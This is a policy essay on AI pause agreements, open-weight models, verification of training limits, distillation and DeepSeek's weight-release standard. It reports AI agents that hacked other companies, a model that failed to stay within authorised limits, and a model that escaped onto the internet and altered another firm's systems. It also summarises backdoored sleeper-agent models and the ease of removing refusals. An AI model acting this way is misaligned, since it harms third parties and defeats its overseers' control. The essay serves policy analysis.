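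Discovering cheating in time gets harder as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. At the start, a cheating follower needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of pausing it needs 8.6, and after two years 5.7. The countries therefore have to monitor each other more and more closely, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months. Gan made up the payoffs, so the months are useful only for showing the direction of these effects.

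His analysis has only two countries and no third competitor, but we can use his numbers to estimate the effect of one. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, with 0.9 coming from a lower chance of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. If an outsider with capable open models kept the chance of catastrophe at 40% whatever the two countries did, each would gain only the 0.6. To make an agreement worthwhile, they would need about 31 months to respond to cheating instead of 7, and they have at most 12. The agreement would fail even though neither country had become less trustworthy. This is an extreme case, because an outsider that learns from the leaders would slow down when they did.

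### What the calculations leave out

The simple formula assumes that everyone moves at a constant speed. If AI speeds up AI research, a follower a few months behind could be far behind in ability, or could close the gap very suddenly. The formula also assumes only one follower. Several open developers can learn from each other's published weights, so the rest might keep going at nearly their old speed if the leaders stopped.

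The leaders can also restart when they see the follower catching up, and a leader that is overtaken may still win. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader waits for three years and the follower overtakes it, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from.

Finally, a developer that publishes its weights now may later stop. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish theirs partly because it helps them compete with stronger closed models, and a company that reached the frontier might prefer to charge for access, as Alibaba does with its large Qwen 4. In that case, the leaders would lose their lead by pausing, but the most dangerous capabilities would not become public.

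### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model follows much the same rule, since it can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

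Events from July onwards fit less well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paused training after its agents hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped some riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. In November, OpenAI disclosed another training pause, and Anthropic delayed training its next model until January.

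Both companies did this voluntarily, even though competition from open models was unusually strong. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 five days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November. So a company can slow down to some extent while rivals are publishing capable models.

But most of these pauses sacrificed little. With d at 0.5, a two-week pause shortens a lead of four to eight months by about one week. Anthropic's delay of about two months is more substantial, although a company can keep improving its existing models while it waits to train a new one. The two companies also slowed down in some of the same months, so neither gave the other much chance to gain ground. And OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, since a model that attacks other companies creates legal and commercial problems for its developer. These pauses don't show that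 either company would pause for a year to protect other people.

It is hard to tell how much of the pressure to keep going came from open models. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a slowdown would give the lead to China, whose open models are closing the gap. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote more generally of "intense competitive pressure". In Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, the danger is the Chinese Communist Party catching up, which could happen whether or not Chinese companies publish their weights.

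The timing suggests that closed rivals mattered more than open ones. Anthropic dropped its pledge five months before Kimi K3 appeared, and OpenAI paused just as K3 was getting the most attention. If open models had been the main pressure, we might expect the opposite. Two events are weak evidence, and DeepSeek had been putting pressure on American companies since early 2025. But closed rivals are also closer in capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026, while the best open models are at least four months behind.

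Investors are another source of pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments like that would need its revenue to grow quickly even if every rival offered to wait.

How long a developer can pause without being overtaken depends on its nearest rival that isn't pausing, and that rival changes as more developers join. If Anthropic pauses alone, OpenAI could overtake it very quickly. If all the American companies pause together, the nearest rivals are Chinese developers of open models, which are four to eight months behind. If those developers pause too, Scher and colleagues think the next-closest rival would need a couple of years to catch up. Open models are therefore a weak reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to refuse a joint pause of a few weeks,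 but a strong reason to want China's developers included before agreeing to a year-long pause.

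## Can limits on training be enforced once capable weights are public?

A year-long pause that included China's developers would last only if each side could check that the other had stopped training. This would still be possible after capable weights are public, because training a new frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Governments can find and inspect machines on that scale, but they can't find every copy of a model that people have already downloaded.

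### What an agreement can still control

Governments can limit future training runs, chip sales, the use of large data centres and the release of new weights, because each involves a company with an address, employees and a lot to lose. They don't have this leverage over copies of weights that are already public.

Scher and colleagues would cap further training of those copies at 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to train all of Kimi K3 on about six billion tokens. That is 600 times as many as would probably be enough to remove the model's refusals. The cap may allow even more tokens, because each one takes fewer operations in a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the model for any given task. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that developers who are short of chips often use this design.

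Governments therefore have to act before a developer publishes a model's weights. China's draft export rules of October 2026 exempt technology that is already public, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to hurry to release new models before the rules become final. Any agreement on future releases would create the same incentive if governments negotiated it in public for months.

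### How inspectors could look for hidden training

Inspectors would have to find the chips and then work out how their owners were using them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips, while a cheat could spread a training run over many sites. Inspectors could start right away by visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras.

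Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers around the world, and the delay before each answer would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. This is less intrusive than a visit. But each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and colleagues add that an owner could refuse to update the chip's built-in software. They think inspectors will need physical access for now.

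To check what the chips are doing, Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting". The owner keeps a register of jobs, inspectors confirm it, and both sides work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a banned run. Suppose inspectors examine 90 days of activity at a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 13% of the available chip time, so inspectors would have to account for 87% of it to rule one out. A lower limit is much harder to check, because a run of 10^24 FLOP would take only 1.3% of the time and inspectors would have to account for almost 99%.

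Checking that the register is accurate is also difficult. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the registered jobs, but neither side wants to hand over its models and code, so the reruns would need a data centre that both sides trust. Measuring electricity use reveals fewer secrets, but a determined state could disguise training as something else.

A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and slow links to everything else. Such a group could answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. People could therefore keep using open models. A group of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, enough to run Kimi K3 without compressing it. However, the same group could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP by itself in about three months, and one of 10^25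 FLOP in two and a half years. The method could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but not the ceiling that Scher and colleagues want.

Inspectors could also combine methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
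- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

They think each could eventually give meaningful evidence of compliance on its own. But a state could probably get around the three technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Intelligence agencies could follow a group of that size, but a state would find it hard to keep so many people quiet.

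These checks don't help much with chips that inspectors don't know about. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At 2025 prices, that money would buy up to 80,000 H100s, and a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 13,000. The charges are only allegations, and servers contain more than chips, but the case suggests how many chips could already be missing from the records. The paper also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Locating those chips wouldn't show who was using them, so an agreement would also need records of the data centres' customers.

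Although Anthropic has an interest in tighter chip controls, some of its evidence suggests that an agreement could be enforced. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If that is right, a Chinese developer that lost access to foreign chips couldn't easily replace them with Chinese ones, and inspectors could concentrate on a few factories.

### Limits from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP

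Governments and researchers have chosen training compute thresholds that differ by up to a factor of 10,000. For each threshold, the table estimates how many H100s it would take to complete a training run of that size in 90 days, assuming Scher and colleagues' optimistic speed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or model | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft superintelligence treaty: inspectors must approve the run | 1 or 2 |
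| 10^24 | Draft superintelligence treaty: ban | 130 |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | 520 |
| 5 × 10^24 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 650 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: developer takes on extra safety duties | 1,300 |
| 2 × 10^25 | Largest Chinese models, on Epoch AI's estimates | 2,600 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53; China's draft export rules | 13,000 |

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for operations that use thousands of chips for several months, like the runs at the bottom of the table. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 130 chips, which would cost about $4 million, so a ban at that level would require inspectors to watch much smaller sites than most verification research covers.

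A threshold that applies to both the United States and China can also restrict developers in only one of them. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 FLOP, so a shared threshold at that level would at first restrict only developers outside China. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the largest Chinese models, including some that compete directly with American ones.

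China's draft avoids this problem because it would also cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, and models that rank in the global top ten on measures such as performance or use. Counting parameters makes sense for mixture-of-experts models, whose training takes few operations for their size. But a developer can build a model just under the limit, and companies that test models often disagree about which ones are in the top ten.

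Published weights make one part of verifying training limits easier, because anyone can count a model's parameters and testers in two countries can confirm that they have the same files. But inspectors can't tell from the files how many tokens the developer trained the model on, so they would still need data centre records to calculate the training compute.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

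If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a result that needs C FLOP today will need

C / g^t

after t years. With the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If algorithms improved six times a year, it would need about 2.8 × 10^24, less than DeepSeek-R1 took. A Chinese developer whose largest runs stayed at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could get the result after about 18 months at the slower rate and 11 months at the faster one.

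Inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. To keep preventing models of the same capability, Scher and colleagues would have to lower their limit of 16 H100s to about five after one year and about two after the second. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to matter, and they don't think governments should monitor those even if they could. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

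Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical staff could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The two governments would therefore have to keep agreeing to stricter limits just to keep the treaty as effective as it was at the start.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, are less worried about this drift because efficiency also helps the leaders. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Many more people could then afford that classifier, but anyone who still had $1,000 could build a better one. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover a dangerous capability first. Governments that supervise those companies will get some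 warning before others can reproduce it.

How much this helps depends on what the threshold is for. A government that wants to test each new capability when it first appears can let the threshold rise with the frontier and ignore smaller developers. But to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands, it has to keep lowering the threshold, whatever the leading developers do. Pilz and colleagues also recognise that a lead is worth less once a model can already do the task in question. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it doesn't matter much that a better model exists.

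Their argument also assumes that the leaders keep training larger models. Under a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the leaders couldn't use their extra chips to stay ahead, so anyone who could afford a run of that size might catch up. A leader that publishes its weights loses its head start immediately, because everyone else can use the model without paying to train it.

### Copying is cheap, but running is not

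With a fast home internet connection of one gigabit per second, downloading the compressed weights of Kimi K3 takes about three hours. Running the model is much harder. At 4 bits for each parameter, the weights alone fill

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes

or 1.4 terabytes, before the model has done any work. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take 18 of them, which cost more than $500,000 at 2025 prices. The model needs further memory for the text it is working on.

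Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s for undeclared clusters would give governments some control over how people use the largest open models. The limit covers memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so anyone who ran K3 entirely on AI chips would exceed the limit. Its purpose is to prevent secret training, but it would also show inspectors where most of the capacity for running very large models was.

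The control has gaps. A patient user could keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper, and accept slower output. Others could rent access from a host that does little to vet its customers. Many attackers don't need the largest models. DeepSeek's small Flash models dominated the ARTEX systems that the FBI examined, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B takes up only 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

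Scher and Thiergart think supervising every copy of a model would be difficult even if its developer kept it private. Their most promising idea is to keep the weights in a secure data centre and monitor that data centre closely, which is impossible once the developer publishes them. So an agreement could make it expensive to run the largest open models secretly on a large scale, for instance to operate thousands of hacking agents at once, but it couldn't stop a few people from using one.

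### How much do open developers depend on closed models?

Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than their training compute alone would suggest. If the leading American models take 10^26 FLOP, five times as much as the largest Chinese ones, and algorithms improve threefold each year, Chinese developers should be about 18 months behind. The measured lag is four to eight months. This comparison is rough because American developers rarely publish their training compute, but the difference still needs explaining, and American companies and officials attribute it to distillation.

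NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also alleges that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. The agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A training limit measured in FLOP has a similar omission, since it counts the operations used to train the student model but not those used to train the teacher.

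Most of the detailed numbers come from Anthropic. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from an American think tank, collects them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | At least 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | At least 13 million |
| Moonshot | At least 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | At least 150,000 |

Anthropic says about 49,000 fraudulent accounts were involved. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts, which also cover different periods. The counts are a poor guide to how much each company gained, because a small set of well-chosen answers can be more useful than millions of routine ones.

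OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported on 30 September in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to the campaign and attributed a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot. A later report, citing anonymous sources, said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of V4.1 Flash. Nobody has published account records or training data that would confirm it.

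Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. According to an American official, Chinese officials in private talks in July were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment.

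The best independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. Because the researchers described it themselves, the use of American models' answers to train Chinese models is well established. The documents don't confirm the use of fraudulent accounts or the size of the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

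They also can't show how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The timing doesn't show which view is right. SCSP puts the gap between the two countries on the Epoch Capabilities Index at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Anthropic dates Alibaba's campaign, the largest in the table, to April to June 2026, more than a year after the gap was narrowest. But the agencies allege that DeepSeek was already distilling American models in 2024, before it released R1.

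Amodei, who blames distillation for the narrow gap, wrote for Anthropic in July that it can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but can't produce equal or better models. Anthropic also believes that developers need a minimum amount of computing power to distil effectively. If so, limits on chips would restrict distillation too. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

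If that dependence is strong, a pause by the leaders would also slow their followers. The share d in the catch-up formula represents this effect. American companies could slow the followers further by blocking distillation, and the results would help show how large d is. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are so close, the gap should start to widen.

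Limits on training may not be enforceable if only one company improves its defences. IBTimes UK's sources say that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. Closed developers would therefore have to act together, for instance by sharing information about suspicious accounts. They still couldn't stop a developer from learning from published weights, because anyone can run a downloaded model without an account. But the best open models are months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that could learn only from open models would have to close that gap on its own.

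## What could a shared standard for releasing weights contain?

A developer can test, change or hold back a model only until it publishes the weights, so a release standard has to apply before publication. The newest example is the policy on severe AI risks that DeepSeek announced on 3 December 2026. The policy binds only DeepSeek, but it has most of the parts an international standard would need. Its weaknesses would matter more if every developer adopted it.

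### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek looks at four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer a model, modify it or switch it off. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the frontier, then assigns one of three levels, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes:

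- L1: The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the ordinary safety assessment.
- L2: The model at least matches the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier. DeepSeek has to reduce the risks and check the model against its "red lines", the limits beyond which it considers a risk unacceptable. A new ethics committee then has to approve the release.
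- L3: The model matches or exceeds the frontier. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it finds a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and records its reasons.

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website or API and whether to publish its weights (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). It could therefore sell access to a model whose weights it never releases. It could also postpone publication, release a different version instead or limit particular abilities.

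Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is worse than the best open model at biology but better at hacking. With made-up scores, the comparison might look like this:

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Frontier | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 50 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 50 | 70 | L1 |

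According to Inc. Russia, a model belongs in L3 if it reaches the frontier in even one area. If the same rule applies one level down, DeepSeek would have to treat this model as L2, even if it had little ability in biology. DeepSeek could move it to L1 by removing enough hacking ability to lower its hacking score from 60 to below 55.

### Testing what people will download

DeepSeek plans to test every model it may publish, and to do so without the filters that protect its hosted service. People who download a model can also retrain it, so this test is necessary but not sufficient. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of other open models. A shared standard could require everyone who releases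 weights to run this kind of test. Countries would have to agree on how much retraining to require, because a model that is still harmless after a day of retraining may not be after a month.

DeepSeek also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Liu notes that a model able to deceive people may have no tendency to do so. This distinction matters a lot for loss of control, because most people will run the model as it comes, but much less for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can retrain a downloaded model to follow malicious instructions. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American models. Businesses should worry about that difference, but a standard for weights should judge the risk of misuse mainly by ability.

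### Safeguards that survive the download

Most models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and these refusals are easy to remove. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that removing them takes only minutes in some cases. *Security Stress Test*, by the safety organisation FAR.AI, calls DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards brittle.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models learned little of the material and still did badly on it after further training on 300 million tokens of related text. Methods that try to erase knowledge after training have generally failed after much less further training. The filtered models did about as well as ordinary ones on other subjects, and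 the filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can build a lasting safeguard into published weights. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information if a user supplied it in a prompt. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that large might infer some of what its developer left out. A government or a rich company could also do far more retraining than the researchers tried.

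Filtering seems less promising for cyber abilities, because hacking draws on the same programming skills that customers pay for. In Moonshot's own test, removing cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training only modestly weakened its hacking ability. Alibaba and Tencent have also released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to the Bulgarian outlet Actualno.

A developer has to filter data before training, possibly months before it decides whether to publish the weights. If a standard applied only at release, the developer would already have paid for training, and its reviewers would be under pressure to approve the model. Countries that want filtering would therefore have to agree on a rule that covers training, at least for biology.

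### Releasing in stages

IT之家 reports that DeepSeek will consider a staged release for L2 models. A developer could first give security companies and hospitals access through its own servers, then open the hosted service to everyone, and publish the weights last. At each stage it could watch how people try to misuse the model, and stop if it found something alarming.

The delay also gives defenders time. If the developer holds the weights back for S months, people are exposed for S months less:

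exposure = D − L − S − A

As before, D is the time defenders need, L is the open-weight lag and A is the time attackers need. If D is six months, L is four months and A is close to zero, defenders are exposed for two months. A two-month delay in releasing the weights would remove that exposure. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after its hosted launch, and a delay of that length would remove about a fifth of the exposure. Both estimates assume that nobody else publishes a comparable model in the meantime.

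The early stages of a release should probably offer only hosted access. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

### How one lax release moves the baseline

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other developers have already released. In the example above, suppose a rival publishes a model that scores 62 in cyber, without any review. DeepSeek's model, which scores 60, is now weaker than the strongest open model in every area, so it drops from L2 to L1. DeepSeek could then publish it without a red-line analysis or committee approval, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

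Only releases at L2 or L3, or by developers who ignore the standard, can raise this baseline, because an L1 release is by definition weaker than an existing open model. If every careful developer used DeepSeek's levels, the least careful developer would determine how much review the others had to do. In the extreme case, if someone published a model at the frontier, no model would be classed as L2, and every model below the frontier would be L1.

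The threshold for L3 moves too. Suppose closed models can give dangerous help with a virus this month, and DeepSeek's models can do the same six months later. By then the closed models will probably have improved, so DeepSeek's models will be below the frontier and count as L2. As long as DeepSeek stays behind, its models may rarely reach the level at which it normally withholds weights.

Testers would also struggle to tell the levels apart. In early 2026, the best open models trailed the frontier by about 8 points on Epoch AI's general index, which would be the full width of the L2 band. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 was 11 points wide. If tests in a single risk area are no more precise, the same model could plausibly fall into any of the three levels, and its developer would have a strong incentive to prefer the lowest.

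A relative baseline still has some merit. Once a stronger model is public, withholding a weaker one protects few people and deprives users of whatever the weaker one does better. Customers who need to run a model on their own machines could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot instead. But attackers care about more than ability. Those who used ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's small, cheap Flash models, and a model like that could easily be L1. A better comparison would also include the cost of carrying out a given attack with the new model and with the models already available.

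### Why absolute limits are hard to set

An absolute limit depends on what a model can do, regardless of what other models can do. CNAS argues for judging Chinese models this way because a model well behind the frontier can still be useful in a cyberattack. A lax release by one developer wouldn't loosen the limit for anyone else.

A shared standard is hard to define in a way that people can test. Suppose governments agreed that no published model may make a novice more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed at the laboratory steps for producing a virus. The 2026 trial of mid-2025 models couldn't have settled whether those models met this limit, because its uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 included 1.5. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many people, or roughly 600. The trial was also published more than half a year after the models it tested, which is about as long as open-weight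 models lag behind closed ones.

Developers will have to rely on quicker substitutes, such as exams for models and the opinions of specialists. According to Actualno, DeepSeek's red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning. Honest experts at two companies could set such lines in quite different places. An agreement would help even if all it did was commit countries to the same lines and the same tests for them.

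Governments could also keep a relative baseline but restrict which models count towards it. The voluntary rules that developers can follow to comply with the EU AI Act take this approach. They allow a developer to do a lighter assessment if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. There must be good reason to consider the reference model's own risks acceptable, which rules out reckless releases by others.

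The right choice probably differs by subject. For a narrow set of biological abilities, an absolute limit seems worthwhile despite its flaws, because a mistake could be catastrophic and filtering gives developers a way to comply. In cybersecurity, nearly every good programming model would exceed a strict limit, so a relative baseline based on approved models is more realistic.

### Who decides, and what they publish

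DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts if it thinks they are needed. So some of the people who approve a release will have work that depends on it. Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

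DeepSeek has also tried outside review, commissioning Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a version of its main model (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). Concordia AI published its assessment on 25 November. DeepSeek usually puts a model's date in its name, so the assessment probably came out more than three months after the model. Under a shared standard, reviewers would have to finish before the weights are released, and someone other than the developer should choose them.

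In 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reported that DeepSeek was testing for severe risks but hadn't announced the results. The company now promises a model card, a short document describing the model, with every release of a general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. Even a brief account of the safety tests would be unusual in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them.

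DeepSeek has to record an L3 model's safety margin internally. This lets the committee trace later why it approved a release, but outsiders can't judge the decision unless DeepSeek shares the record. A shared standard could require each developer to publish its conclusion and the kinds of tests it ran, and to give the sensitive details only to government testers. It should also cover models that a developer decides not to release, because rivals working on something similar would benefit most from knowing the reason.

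### Can rivals test each other's open models?

Stephen Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that open weights are an unusually good subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Researchers in either country can download the other's models and check them against a standard, so neither side has to rely on blind trust or send inspectors into data centres. Both governments also value open models and would face a public backlash if one caused a disaster. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group, which could later draft standards for high-risk open models.

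Checking a developer's safety claims about a model with released weights is easier than checking whether the developer obeyed a limit on training. If a developer claims that its model has no dangerous biological skills, a foreign laboratory can run the same tests on the same weights, and a false claim could quickly embarrass the developer.

The main problem is that foreign testers get the weights at the same moment as everyone else, when it is too late to stop the release. To check a model beforehand, they would need access to unpublished weights, which takes as much trust as testing a closed model. After publication, testers can still warn defenders and check whether a developer's earlier promises were honest. CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release, which is enough time for a first warning but far too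 little for a thorough study.

The files also reveal little about how the developer made the model. Testers can't see which data the developer used, whether it filtered out dangerous material or how much the model learned from a rival's model, so they can only look for the effects of those choices.

Deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have to find it by chance, and if it were any sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10^15 possibilities. American officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors, although Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research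 shows* notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one.

Tests can also miss abilities that appear later, when people retrain a model or connect it to better tools. For example, a test of the DeepSeek model alone might not have shown what it could do inside ARTEX. A good result on release day means only that the testers found no danger using the methods they had. A standard could require new tests when better tools appear, but those tests could only warn people.

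Test results for one model don't necessarily apply to its descendants. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and asked it about Uyghur detention camps, according to Semafor. A DeepSeek model had claimed there was no evidence that the camps existed, but the new model described them. This change was welcome, but the same kind of training could just as easily remove a safeguard, and no agreement could ensure that every descendant of a popular model is tested.

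### What Europe and the United States review

The EU AI Act already covers some open models. Developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Whether or not they publish the weights, developers of models that pose systemic risk have to test them (including by trying to break their safeguards), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

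The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though such an order couldn't reach downloaded copies.

DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match those in the voluntary EU rules, though the EU rules also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. The overlap may be because DeepSeek wants to sell in Europe, but it still means that a large Chinese developer and European regulators already agree on most of what to test for, which would save negotiators some work.

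In the United States, by contrast, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of high-risk frontier models before release. The administration has revealed little about the programme, but MacCarthy wrote on 13 August that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. He attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and others against restrictions on open models.

Meta's plans show how odd this exclusion is. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, the government could review Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta can switch off, but not Muse Spark 1.2, which nobody could recall once its weights were published.

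Testing an open model can be useful even though anyone can strip out its safeguards. Testers can measure what the model does without them, as DeepSeek plans to do, and the developer can keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous. A common defence of the exclusion is that removable safeguards make testing pointless. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply to this defence, which is that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, for instance through distillation.

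MacCarthy would ban models that fail. He thinks the government could enforce a ban through Hugging Face, where most people download weights, and through the cloud companies that run them. That is plausible for the largest models, since few people own the hardware to run them. A small model is much harder to suppress, because one person with a copy can pass it on to anyone.

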